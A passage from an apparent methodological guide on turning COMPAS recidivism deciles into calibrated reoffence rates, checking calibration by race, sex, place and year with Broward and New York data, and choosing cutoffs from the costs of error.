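Shrinkage keeps all ten scores but pulls each rate towards a more stable figure, most strongly where there are few people. The usual version, the beta-binomial model, assumes that the true rates of the bands follow a bell-like or lopsided curve called a beta distribution. In practice it amounts to adding k imaginary people to every band, who reoffend at the overall rate m:

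shrunken rate = (x + k × m) / (n + k)

Suppose the overall rate is 45 percent, k is 10, and 9 of the 10 people at decile 9 reoffended. The shrunken rate is (9 + 4.5) / 20, or 67.5 percent, instead of 90 percent. If 90 of 100 had reoffended, the shrunken rate would be 94.5 / 110, or 86 percent, which is closer to 90 because the 100 real people far outnumber the 10 imaginary ones.

The value of k should depend on how much the true rates differ between bands. If v is the variance of those rates, k is m(1 − m) / v − 1. The ten rates in the Broward table differ so much that k is only about 7, so shrinkage would hardly change them.

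But pulling every rate towards the overall rate ignores the fact that people at decile 9 reoffend more often than average. It is better to pull each rate towards the rate expected at that score, perhaps taken from a neighbouring county or a fitted curve. If the expected rate at decile 9 is 76 percent, the same 9 out of 10 becomes (9 + 7.6) / 20, or 83 percent.

### Rates that fall as the score rises

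In the Broward table, people at decile 9 reoffended slightly less often than people at decile 8. If a judge used the unadjusted rates and set the high-risk cutoff at 73 percent, the label would cover defendants who scored 8 or 10 but not those who scored 9, which would be hard to justify to a defendant who scored 8.

Isotonic regression removes such reversals. It finds the set of rates that never falls as the score rises and is as close as possible to the observed rates, weighting each band by its size. The analyst can do this without special software by going up the scale, merging any two neighbouring bands that are out of order, and checking whether the merged band is now out of order with either neighbour.

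White defendants in Broward provide a case with three bands:

| Decile | Counted rate | After merging 8 and 9 | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 / 114 = 75.4% | 155 / 212 = 73.1% | 201 / 276 = 72.8% |
| 9 | 69 / 98 = 70.4% | 155 / 212 = 73.1% | 201 / 276 = 72.8% |
| 10 | 46 / 64 = 71.9% | 46 / 64 = 71.9% | 201 / 276 = 72.8% |

Deciles 9 and 10 were in the right order at first, but merging 8 and 9 produces a rate of 73.1 percent, above the 71.9 percent at decile 10, so all three have to share one rate. When black and white defendants are counted together, only deciles 8 and 9 are out of order, and they share a rate of 693 / 951, or 72.9 percent.

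Isotonic regression assumes that any fall in the reoffence rate from one score to the next higher one is due to chance. That is probably true when 64 people have the score, but when several hundred do, the analyst should look for a real cause before using it, such as closer supervision of people who score 9.

### Fitting a curve instead

Counting treats the ten deciles as ten separate problems. A logistic curve treats them as one, by assuming that each step up the scale multiplies the odds of reoffending by the same amount. When the input is a score from an existing tool, this is called Platt scaling. Fitted to the 6,150 defendants in the table, the curve is

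log odds of reoffending = −1.26 + 0.267 × decile

so each extra decile multiplies the odds by about 1.31. The formula has two unknowns instead of ten, and people at every score help to determine both. This makes the estimates much steadier. At decile 10, the counted rate has a margin of about 4 points, while the curve's estimate has a margin of about 2. In a county with a tenth as many people, and so only 35 at decile 10, the margins would be about 13 and 6 points. The curve also always rises, so reversals cannot occur, and it gives a rate even for a score that nobody in the sample received.

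These margins are valid only if the log odds rise in a straight line. In Broward they nearly do, and the curve stays within 4 points of the counted rate at every decile. But it gives 27 percent for decile 1, where the counted rate is 23.5 percent and the upper end of its interval is 26.2 percent. Decile 1 is also the largest group, with more than a sixth of the defendants, and the people in it would be harmed most by a table that overstates their risk. More data will not correct this error, because it comes from the shape of the curve.

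Counting is the better choice when there are several hundred people at each score, because it requires no assumption about how the reoffence rate changes with the score. With only a few dozen, the curve's small errors will usually matter less than the noise in the counts. Shrinking the counted rates towards the curve is a sensible compromise, because the result stays close to the counted rate wherever there are enough people.

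### A two-year table for all the defendants

The table of black and white defendants has no fixed follow-up period, so an agency that needs two-year rates cannot use it directly. Exact two-year counts are available for deciles 1 to 4. For deciles 5 to 10, multiplying the odds in the table by 0.85 gives a good approximation of the two-year odds. With deciles 8 and 9 sharing a rate, this method gives an estimate of 2,031 reoffenders across the six deciles, four fewer than the actual 2,035.

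Tested on the four lowest deciles, the approximation comes within about one percentage point of the exact rates. At decile 7 it gives a reoffence rate of 60 percent. A 2016 *Washington Post* article quoted in *Algorithmic Fairness* reported 60 percent for white defendants and 61 percent for black defendants with that score.

| Decile | Defendants | Reoffended within two years | Rate in the published file | Rate without the extra reoffenders |
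|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | 308 | 21% | 16% |
| 2 | 941 | 293 | 31% | 24% |
| 3 | 747 | 281 | 38% | 29% |
| 4 | 769 | 334 | 43% | 35% |
| 5 | 681 | about 316 | 46% | 38% |
| 6 | 641 | about 355 | 55% | 46% |
| 7 | 592 | about 356 | 60% | 51% |
| 8 | 512 | about 356 | 70% | 61% |
| 9 | 508 | about 353 | 70% | 61% |
| 10 | 383 | about 295 | 77% | 70% |
| All | 7,214 | 3,251 | 45% | 36% |

The last column divides the odds at each score by 1.44 to correct roughly for the reoffenders who should not have been in the file, so it is the better guide to what a score meant in Broward. If "high risk" means "more likely than not to reoffend", the label starts at decile 6 under the published rates and at decile 7 under the corrected ones. The corrected rate at decile 7 is 51 percent, which is too close to 50 to be sure the label should start there.

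### Testing the rates on other people

A rate table always matches perfectly when an analyst checks it against the people it was built from. If 27 of 50 people at a score reoffended, the table gives 54 percent, which is exactly the share of those people who reoffended. The match would be just as good if chance had moved the rate far from its true value, and for a band of 50 the typical error is about 7 percentage points. Merging bands or smoothing rates makes the problem worse, because an analyst who tries several ways of doing so will tend to keep the one that fits these particular people best.

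The rates therefore need to be tested on people whose outcomes were not used to calculate them. The analyst can set some people aside for this if the sample is large, but five-fold cross-validation wastes less data when it is small. The analyst divides everyone into five parts, calculates the rates from four, tests those rates on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for testing. The analyst can then calculate the final table from the whole sample.

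Suppose a table gives 60 percent for decile 7, and 52 of 100 new people with that score reoffend. The interval for 52 out of 100 runs from 42 to 62 percent, so this result is no reason to reject the table. The same rate among 1,000 people would be. The most informative test group is people the agency assessed after the original sample, because officials will also use the table on later cases.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* reports the results of such a test, though with income instead of crime. Benger and Ligett predicted which Californians in a census survey earned more than $50,000. They sorted the predictions for each sex into 100 equal-sized bins and counted the share of high earners in each bin, using five-fold cross-validation. They then chose a decision rule that should have given men and women the same PPV, and tested it on the fifth of the people they had set aside. Over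 100 repetitions, the PPVs of the two sexes differed by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The gap grew when they calculated the rates from less data, but with a tenth of the data it usually stayed below one point.

In their COMPAS example, they calculated the rates and applied them to the same defendants, so they never tested the rates on new people. That probably did little harm, because they used the ten existing deciles unchanged and each had hundreds of members. A county that did the same with 300 people would average only 30 per decile, too few for reliable rates.

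Errors in single rates also matter less once an agency groups people under a label. The PPV at any cutoff is an average of the rates at and above it, weighted by the number of people at each score. Benger and Ligett prove that the error in the PPV therefore cannot exceed the largest error in those rates. It is usually much smaller, because some rates are too high and others too low. When Benger and Ligett changed the rates by up to 10 points in a simulation, the PPV gaps between groups were typically well within what the limit allows.

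### What the new scale leaves unchanged

Replacing each decile score with its reoffence rate doesn't change how people are ranked or the error rates at any cutoff, as long as each higher decile has a higher reoffence rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives a short proof.

Let r(d) be the reoffence rate for decile d, and choose any cutoff c. Because r rises with d, people at decile c or above have rates of at least r(c), and people below decile c have lower rates. Labelling everyone at decile c or above therefore picks out the same people as labelling everyone with a rate of r(c) or above. Both rules give the same numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so every measure that depends on those numbers is also the same, including the FPR, FNR, PPV, FOR and likelihood ratios. The AUC is unchanged too, because it depends only on which member of each pair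 has the higher score, and converting deciles to rates preserves that order.

In Broward, for example, "5 or above" and "46 percent or above" pick out the same 3,317 defendants.

The proof requires reoffence rates to rise strictly from each decile to the next. The raw counts for black and white defendants break this condition because they give decile 9 a lower rate than decile 8. Isotonic regression removes this reversal but gives the two deciles the same rate. An agency that looks only at the rates therefore cannot set a cutoff at 9. Cutoffs that don't separate the tied deciles work as before.

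Merging deciles 8 and 9 also changes the AUC, because it creates ties. Before the merger, there were 44,069 pairs in which a reoffender at decile 9 ranked above a non-reoffender at decile 8, and 45,326 in which a reoffender at decile 8 ranked below a non-reoffender at decile 9. After it, all of these pairs are ties and count as half right, which raises the AUC by less than 0.0001. Merging two bands lowers the AUC if the higher band has the higher reoffence rate.

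A tie matters in practice when an agency has fewer places than people. If a treatment programme can take 600 of the 951 people at deciles 8 and 9, their shared rate can't be used to choose which 600. Benger and Ligett's mathematics allows a lottery among people with the same score. Most agencies would find it easier to keep the decile on the form beside the rate and take people at decile 9 first, even though people who scored 9 in Broward had reoffended no more often than those who scored 8.

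## Checking the rates across groups, places and years

A rate table can be accurate for a whole county and still be too high for the women in it, or wrong for a neighboring county. To check, an analyst recalculates the rates separately for each group, place or year and compares the results.

### Testing one table on several groups

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whatever their group. The direct test is to tabulate each group's reoffence rate at every score, with intervals, and compare them. In the Broward counts recovered earlier, 233 of the 286 black defendants at decile 10 (81 percent) reoffended before the records ended, as did 46 of the 64 white defendants (72 percent). The margin of error on the gap is about 12 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

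Ten scores also mean ten comparisons. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. A single test across all the bands avoids this. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, sorts predictions into ten bands and calculates how many white people in each band would not have reoffended if their rate had matched that of black people in the same band. A chi-square test compares those numbers with the actual ones. For a logistic regression model the statistic was 47.7, well above the 17 or so needed to reject equal calibration. The formula treats the numbers for white people as exact, although they are estimates too, so the p-values need some caution. With a large dataset, such a test will reject equal calibration even when the gap is trivial.

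An analyst should therefore also report how big the miscalibration is. Two measures are common:

observed-to-expected ratio = people in the group who reoffended / sum of the probabilities the table gives them

average calibration error = average gap between the table's rate and the group's actual rate, weighted by the number of people in each band

A ratio below 1 means the table overstates the group's risk. Errors can cancel out in the ratio when the table's rate is too high at one score and too low at another. They can't cancel out in the average error, which ignores the direction of each gap.

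The table below applies the pooled Broward rates to each group, using 61.4 percent for scores of 5 or more and 31.2 percent for lower scores. The counts by race come from ProPublica, and the counts by sex come from Downey's *Fairness by Gender*.

| Group | Reoffended, scores 5–10 | Reoffended, scores 1–4 | Expected reoffenders | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 63.0% | 35.0% | 1,809 | 1,901 | 1.05 |
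| White | 59.1% | 28.8% | 1,023 | 966 | 0.94 |
| Men | 63.5% | 33.0% | 2,638 | 2,753 | 1.04 |
| Women | 51.3% | 24.3% | 613 | 498 | 0.81 |

If the pooled rates were right for women, the number who reoffended would differ from the prediction by about 35 in either direction by chance. The actual number was 115 lower than predicted, and the average calibration error for women is 8.3 percentage points.

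### What Broward shows by race and by sex

The racial gaps in that table arise partly from its two wide bands. If white defendants with low scores are closer to decile 1, on average, than black defendants with low scores, they will reoffend less often even when each decile carries the same risk for both groups. Chouldechova compared the groups at all ten scores, with 95 percent intervals, and found COMPAS approximately calibrated by race, although 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants in the file reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp had reached the same conclusion with a regression.

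ProPublica's own analysis points slightly the other way. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for black defendants was 2.99, so the bands seemed to separate white defendants somewhat better. The difference just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057), and this analysis too used wide bands. Chouldechova's decile-by-decile check is better evidence, but like any comparison of rearrests, it can miss the kind of bias that Zilka and colleagues found.

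Calibration by race in one tool also does not guarantee it in another. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examined PATTERN, which federal prisons use, on 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN's AUCs were high, from 0.745 to 0.776, but its general recidivism scales overpredicted reoffending for black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

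The Broward result is much clearer for sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same rating. Downey found that women reoffended less often than men at every score, and that women typically scored one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* confirms that the relative patterns by race and sex remain after the correction for extra reoffenders, though the reoffence rates are lower.

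Error rates alone would not have revealed this, because they were similar for both sexes. The false positive rate was 32.4 percent for men and 32.1 percent for women, and the false negative rate was 37.1 percent for men and 39.2 percent for women. The score also ranked people about equally well within each sex, with AUCs of 0.71 for men and 0.69 for women. But the same score corresponded to different probabilities of reoffending for men and women, which a separate table for women would correct. Northpointe sold a version of the test for women, but Broward did not use it.

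### The New York probation study

The fullest published rate table for COMPAS comes from New York. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) followed people who began probation in 2009 in 56 counties outside New York City. Of 26,315 admissions, 16,303 were usable. The largest excluded groups were people with no COMPAS record (18 percent) and people assessed too long before or after probation began (13 percent). The outcome was any fingerprintable arrest for a felony or misdemeanour within two years.

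Overall, 34 percent of the probationers were rearrested. The rate rose at every decile, and the AUC was 0.71. The rates were 16.9 percent in the low band, 32.7 percent in the medium band and 53.8 percent in the high band.

| Decile | People | All | Penal-law cases | Traffic-law cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,634 | 9.1% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1,156 | 16.1% | 19.9% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 1,513 | 19.1% | 25.2% | 12.0% |
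| 4 | 1,757 | 22.8% | 29.4% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 1,465 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 1,595 | 33.1% | 37.8% | 17.4% |
| 7 | 1,661 | 36.4% | 40.9% | 18.7% |
| 8 | 1,694 | 42.6% | 45.8% | 26.3% |
| 9 | 1,797 | 52.6% | 54.0% | 43.2% |
| 10 | 2,031 | 64.1% | 65.4% | 50.0% |

Lansing judged the scale effective partly because actual and "expected" rates were close. This is weaker evidence than a match with independent predictions would be, because the expected rates came from a logistic curve fitted to the same 16,303 people. Such a curve always predicts the right total for the people it was fitted to, so the observed-to-expected ratio had to be 1. The average calibration error of about 2 points shows only that a smooth curve describes the ten rates well.

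Comparing actual rates with the same expected rates is more informative for subgroups, where the two need not match. Traffic-law cases, nearly all of them drunk driving, made up 28 percent of the study. Their actual rearrest rate was below the curve at every decile, and more than 20 points below it at deciles 7 and 8. If the counted rates for everyone are used as the expected rates, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.63 for traffic-law cases and 1.10 for penal-law cases. The scale still ranked people in roughly the right order within each group, with an AUC of 0.68 in both. But a drunk driver who scored 8 was less likely to be rearrested than a burglar or drug offender who scored 4. The scale's equation did not include the type of law, and Lansing recommended a specialised test for drink-driving risk.

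The equation included age, but the expected rates were still wrong for the youngest and oldest people. Among 16-year-olds, 57.7 percent were rearrested, against an expected 48.1 percent. From the mid-forties onwards, the scale mostly overstated risk, by as much as 12 percentage points. For people in their fifties, the published figures imply about 247 expected rearrests and 164 actual ones. Lansing suggests that the scale had too little information about teenagers, whose records were short or sealed, and gave too much weight to older people's long records because the equation had no term for the fading importance of a record. The data used to build the scale also included few people from either group.

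Rates also varied by county, even with the same state, instrument and decile boundaries. Among people rated high risk, 83 of 117 in Jefferson County were rearrested (71 percent), compared with 22 of 70 in Clinton County (31 percent). These are extremes picked from more than 50 counties, but their intervals, 62–78 and 22–43 percent, are far apart.

### "Low" in New York and "low" in Broward

Among people who scored 1 to 4, 16.9 percent reoffended in New York and 1,216 of 3,897, or 31.2 percent, in Broward. The two studies counted different things, so these rates do not show that people with low scores are almost twice as likely to reoffend in Florida.

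| | New York | Broward |
|---|---|---|
| People | On probation, 28% for traffic-law offences | Assessed before trial |
| Scale | Customised for the state's probationers | Standard COMPAS |
| Reoffence | Fingerprintable felony or misdemeanour arrest | New charge leading to a jail booking |
| Records | State criminal history system | County clerk |
| Time in custody | Not subtracted | Subtracted |
| Known selection error | Excludes 6% of admissions, whose first rearrest came before the assessment | Includes 998 extra reoffenders |
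| Period | Began probation in 2009 | Assessed in 2013 and 2014 |

Removing Broward's extra reoffenders lowers its figure to 23.9 percent and closes half the gap. Leaving out New York's traffic-law cases as well raises the low-risk rate there to 22.5 percent, which reduces the difference to little more than one point.

That near-match doesn't prove that a low score means the same thing in both places. New York's rates are too low because people in jail had less opportunity to offend, and because the study dropped some people who were rearrested early. Broward's records miss offences in other counties. Probation supervision could have prevented some offences and exposed others. Nobody has measured these effects, and they could offset one another by chance.

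The length of follow-up matters at least as much. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) cites a study of a violence tool in which the base rate was 15 percent after 3.5 years, 31 percent after 6 and 43 percent after 10. An agency that uses a table from elsewhere therefore has to use the table's definitions as well, including its follow-up period.

### Adjusting a borrowed table

An agency with some outcomes of its own can correct someone else's table in three steps, each of which needs more data than the one before. The first two use the formula

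log odds in the new place = a + b × log odds in the borrowed table

The agency first keeps b at 1 and chooses a so that the expected number of reoffenders equals the actual number. This multiplies the odds at every score by the same factor. If the adjusted table is too flat or too steep, the agency also estimates b. If the rates still don't fit, it discards the borrowed table and recounts each band.

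Suppose New York had borrowed Broward's corrected two-year rates. The table would have predicted about 7,300 rearrests, when there were about 5,500.

| Decile | Borrowed from Broward | After shifting the level | Actual in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 29% | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 24% | 23% |
| 5 | 38% | 27% | 28% |
| 6 | 46% | 34% | 33% |
| 7 | 51% | 38% | 36% |
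| 8 | 61% | 48% | 43% |
| 9 | 61% | 48% | 53% |
| 10 | 70% | 58% | 64% |

Multiplying all the odds by 0.6 corrects the total and reduces the average calibration error from about 10.7 points to 2.5. Adding a slope of 1.09 reduces it only to about 2.2. Much of the remaining error is at decile 8, where Broward's rate is the same as at decile 9 and New York's is 10 points lower. Correcting the error at that decile would require a recount.

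For a small county, a level shift is usually a better choice than a recount. It needs about 385 people in total for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, while a recount needs that many at each score. But a level shift cannot correct an error that affects only one group. New York's table, for example, would be right on average after a level shift, but its rates for drunk drivers would still be far too high.

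### How rates go stale

A table that was accurate when an agency built it can become wrong as policing, crime or the people under supervision change. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested tools that officials in England and Wales were using, comparing predicted with actual reconviction rates for people in the system in 2018. Most of the tools were still accurate, but the two that predict sexual reoffending gave rates that were too low. The researchers classed the error as "very large" for contact offences and "large" for offences involving indecent images of children.

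The composite score for all serious reoffending, which includes both predictors, had only a small error, so an official who checked it alone would have seen little wrong. The contact-offence predictor also ranked people less well than earlier research had found, while the images predictor ranked them very well and mainly needed new probabilities. Craik and colleagues could not tell why the contact predictor had deteriorated, so change over time is a likely but unproven explanation. A companion report, the Ministry of Justice's *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, proposed replacements for both predictors.

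A Chicago study shows more clearly how large the error can be. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who grew up as crime was falling. The models overpredicted arrest by 56 to 89 percent, and did so for black, Latino and white people alike. The simpler model's AUC fell modestly, from 0.73 to 0.67, and that drop would not have revealed how far the probabilities were off.

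Raising or lowering all the predicted rates together would not have been enough, because the link between each risk factor and arrest had changed too. When the researchers retrained the models on the younger group, on average only 53 percent of the people in the old models' riskiest quarter were also in the new models'. These were research models of arrest in the general population, built without a full criminal record, so a reoffending tool may well become outdated more slowly. However, adding recent arrests to the models did not remove the bias.

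An agency can check for both kinds of failure by calculating the AUC and average calibration error for each year's cases, as *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) does for prediction models in general. If the calibration error grows but the AUC holds steady, recalculating the rates will solve the problem. If the AUC also falls, the agency needs a new tool. Federal law requires a yearly check of PATTERN, which is unusual.

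The most recent cases are also the easiest to misread. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026), which studies outcomes such as mortgage defaults, shows that groups followed for a short time can seem to have drifted when they have only had less time to default. On mortgages issued after 2012, correcting for this cut the error in predicted rates by more than half. Broward's published file has the opposite fault, because everyone in it who was assessed after 1 April 2014 is a reoffender. A yearly check would therefore show a sharp but false rise in the reoffence rate in 2014. Comparing only people with the same complete follow-up prevents both mistakes.

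### One table or several

When a group's rates differ clearly from the pooled ones, the agency can give that group its own table. Unlike ordinary recalibration, separate tables can change how people in different groups rank against each other. With separate tables by law type, a New York burglar who scores 4 ranks above a drunk driver who scores 8. With separate tables by sex, a Broward woman who scores 7 would rank near a man who scores 5 or 6.

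The reason for doing this is that a number should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Downey argues that Broward's scores were unfair to women and also made decisions less effective, because a judge who trusted them would jail some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. *Forks Over Knives* notes that newer tools increasingly have separate models for men and women, as PATTERN does. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's complaint that COMPAS took account of his sex, reasoning that this made the score more accurate.

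The objection to accounting for sex is that a man would receive a higher probability than a woman with the same record and answers because of how other men behaved. American courts have not always accepted statistics as a justification for treating the sexes differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, even though the state could show that young men were arrested for drunk driving far more often. The Constitution allows the government to treat the sexes differently only for an important reason and by means closely related to it. Courts have not settled whether accurate risk scores meet that standard in every state.

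Courts apply a stricter test to race, and in *Buck v. Davis* (2017) the Supreme Court ruled for a Texas prisoner after a psychologist had told his jury that being black made him more likely to be violent. The statistical case for separate tables by race is also weaker. Broward's scores were already close to calibrated by race, so separate tables would change little there. Where they would change more, the analyst could not easily tell whether the groups differed in offending or in policing. If one group was policed more heavily, a separate table would give each of its members a higher official probability of reoffending. The federal overprediction for black prisoners is a harder case because separate tables would lower their probabilities but still assign risk by race. The Justice Department has so far tried other remedies, including new cutoffs and work towards counting reconvictions instead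 of rearrests.

Rates for smaller groups are also less precise. Broward's 1,395 women average 140 per decile, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at each score. An agency should therefore shrink the women's rates towards the pooled pattern, or simply shift the whole pooled pattern up or down for women. The present evidence justifies this adjustment for sex, because the gap is large and appears at every score, but not for race. Adjusting for type of offence doesn't raise the same constitutional difficulty, because it is not a protected trait, and the rates for New York's drunk drivers were further from the pooled table than those of any group in Broward.

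## Choosing the cutoff from the costs of error

To turn a reoffence rate into a label, an agency has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and it can then calculate the cutoff from that decision.

### The break-even probability

Let C_FP be the cost of labelling someone high risk who would not have reoffended, and C_FN the cost of failing to label someone who does. The costs can include any harm, not only money. For a person with probability p of reoffending, applying the label has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if he does not reoffend. Withholding it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The label is therefore the better choice when

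p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The break-even probability depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong label. It is 1/2 if the two are equally bad, 1/3 if a miss is twice as bad, and 2/3 if a wrong label is twice as bad.

The agency then looks for the lowest decile whose reoffence rate is above the break-even point. In Broward's corrected table, about 35 of every 100 people at decile 4 reoffend. If a miss counts as two false alarms, leaving all 100 unlabelled is equivalent to 35 × 2 = 70 false alarms, while labelling them all produces 65, so they should be labelled. At decile 3, where 29 in 100 reoffend, the totals are 58 and 71, so they should not be labelled.

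| Judgement about costs | Break-even | Cutoff, corrected rates | Cutoff, published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is twice as bad | 33% | 4 | 3 |
| Both are equally bad | 50% | 7 | 6 |
| A wrong label is twice as bad | 67% | 10 | 8 |

The last two columns differ because the published file contains too many reoffenders. An agency that relied on the file would start the high-risk label one or two deciles too low, given its own view of the costs of error.

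With only ten scores, the cutoff can move only by whole deciles, so a range of cost ratios leads to the same cutoff. The corrected rates at the cutoff and at the decile below it determine the ends of that range.

| Cutoff | Break-even between | How bad a miss is compared with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone) | 0 and 16% | more than 5.3 times |
| 2 | 16 and 24% | 3.2 to 5.3 times |
| 3 | 24 and 29% | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
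| 4 | 29 and 35% | 1.9 to 2.4 times |
| 5 | 35 and 38% | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| 6 | 38 and 46% | 1.2 to 1.7 times |
| 7 | 46 and 51% | 0.96 to 1.2 times |
| 8 | 51 and 61% | 0.63 to 0.96 times |
| 10 | 61 and 70% | 0.43 to 0.63 times |
| Nobody | 70 and 100% | less than 0.43 times |

No ratio puts the cutoff at 9, because deciles 8 and 9 share a rate.

The table also shows how much worse one mistake must be than the other to justify a given cutoff. ProPublica's cutoff of 5 makes sense only if a miss is 1.7 to 1.9 times as bad as a wrong label. Northpointe's high band, which starts at 8, makes sense only if a wrong label is worse than a miss, by a factor of up to 1.6. Neither organisation reasoned this way, so these ratios are implied by the cutoffs and were not intended. They are also sensitive to the data. For a cutoff of 5, the published rates would give a range of 1.2 to 1.3, compared with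 1.7 to 1.9 from the corrected rates.

A "miss" here is any new offence that led to a jail booking, including petty theft. A single ratio can't express the view that missing a shoplifter is less serious than wrongly labelling a harmless person, but that missing a robber is far more serious. Someone who holds that view needs separate rates for violent and other offences, each with its own ratio.

### When the label leads to action

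The formula so far assigns no cost to a correct label. That would be reasonable if the label were only a forecast, but officials act on it, and jail burdens people who would have reoffended as well as those who would not.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, therefore charge the cost of detention to everyone detained. If C is that cost and H is the harm of the crime that detention would prevent, detention does more good than harm when p × H > C, or

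p > C / H

A formula based on the two kinds of error can give the same answer if the cost of a false negative, C_FN, is set at H − C. This is because failing to detain a reoffender causes the harm H but avoids the cost of detention, C. The break-even point is then C / (C + H − C), which simplifies to C / H.

Using H itself as the cost of a miss sets the cutoff too low. Suppose a period of detention is half as bad as the crime it might prevent. The correct break-even point is then 50 percent. Someone who treats a missed crime as twice as bad as a wrongful detention, and puts 2 and 1 into the first formula, gets 33 percent. They would detain people with a 40 percent risk, even though detaining 100 such people would prevent 40 crimes but do as much harm as 50.

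Most interventions also prevent only part of the harm. If e is the share they prevent, the agency should act when

p × e × H > C, or p > C / (e × H)

Suppose a probation programme costs $2,000 per person, counting staff time and the burden on the person, and prevents a quarter of reoffending. If the average reoffence does $20,000 of harm, the break-even reoffence rate is 2,000 / (0.25 × 20,000), or 40 percent. With Broward's corrected rates, the programme should start at decile 6, where it prevents about $2,300 of harm per person, compared with $1,900 at decile 5. If it prevented only a tenth of reoffending, it would not be worth giving to anyone, because even for someone certain to reoffend, the expected benefit would not exceed the $2,000 cost.

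A programme can save more per person by treating people at lower risk if it works better for them. If it prevented 30 percent of reoffending at decile 7 but only 15 percent at decile 10, it would save about $3,060 per person at decile 7 and $2,100 at decile 10. An agency with few places should then give them to the people at decile 7. Agencies can't identify this difference from risk scores alone, because the scores estimate the chance of reoffending (p) and not the programme's effect (e).

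For detention, e is close to 1 while the person is in jail and may be zero or even negative afterwards. The probability therefore has to be the chance of reoffending during the time the person would spend in jail, and Broward's two-year rates are far too high for that. If the risk is constant, a 70 percent chance of reoffending over two years is only about 5 percent in any one month.

*Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, a blog post by the criminologist Wheeler, compares the costs of releasing and detaining a defendant over the same three months. The defendant has a 30 percent chance of committing a crime in that time, and the average crime costs society $10,000, so releasing him has an expected cost of $3,000. Holding him for 90 days costs $200 plus $50 a day, or $4,700. Release is cheaper, and detention would break even only at a risk of 47 percent. The example leaves out lost wages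 and other harm to the defendant, which would raise the break-even point. Court delays also matter, since a faster trial reduces both the cost of detention and the time in which a released defendant could offend.

### Rules that leave the costs unstated

Agencies and researchers often choose a cutoff without mentioning costs, but each of the usual methods implies a cost ratio, which the corrected Broward rates reveal.

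| Rule | Broward cutoff | How bad a miss is compared with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Make the fewest errors | 7 | equally bad |
| Maximise Youden's index | 5 | 1.8 times |
| Keep the PPV at 50% or more | 5 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Fill 1,400 places | 8 | 0.63 to 0.96 times |
| Require a risk above 50% | 7 | equally bad |
| Require a risk above 75% | Nobody | a third as bad |

Choosing the cutoff with *maximum accuracy* gives every error the same weight, so it is the same as the equal-cost rule. It is a weak guide in Broward, where cutoffs of 6, 7 and 8 are all correct for 68 or 69 percent of defendants. But a cutoff of 6 produces about 920 wrong labels and 1,060 misses, while a cutoff of 8 produces about 400 wrong labels and 1,560 misses.

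*Youden's index*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, is the percentage of reoffenders who get the label minus the percentage of non-reoffenders who get it. At a cutoff of 5, it is 63% − 32%, or about 30 percentage points. Extending the label to another decile adds that decile's share of all reoffenders to the first percentage and its share of all non-reoffenders to the second. The index therefore rises whenever the added decile's reoffence rate is above the base rate, so the best cutoff by this measure is the lowest decile with a reoffence rate above the base rate.

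The cost ratio implied by Youden's index is (1 − base rate) / base rate, which does not depend on how serious the offence is. In Broward it is 1.8 for general reoffending. It would be higher for violent reoffending, at about 5, because the base rate is lower, at 16 percent. Even an offence as minor as fare dodging would get a ratio of 99 if only 1 percent of people committed it. Youden's index is useful for comparing tests, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to jail someone.

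A *target PPV* is the minimum share of labelled people who must reoffend. An agency that wants at least half can set the cutoff at decile 5, where the PPV is 52 percent, but not at decile 4, where it is 49 percent. Only 38 percent of the people at decile 5 itself reoffend, but they get the label because people with higher scores raise the average. If enough additional people scored 10, the agency could extend the label to decile 4 and still meet its target, even though the people at decile 4 would be no more likely to reoffend than before.

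With a *fixed capacity*, the agency takes the people with the highest scores until it runs out of places. In Broward, 1,400 places would cover almost everyone at deciles 8 to 10. The limit may be real, but someone chose it when setting the budget, and it makes what happens to each person depend on how many others arrive. If the number of defendants doubled, a person who scored 8 would lose his place. That is tolerable for a treatment programme but much harder to defend for detention, where it would mean jailing someone because a bed was free.

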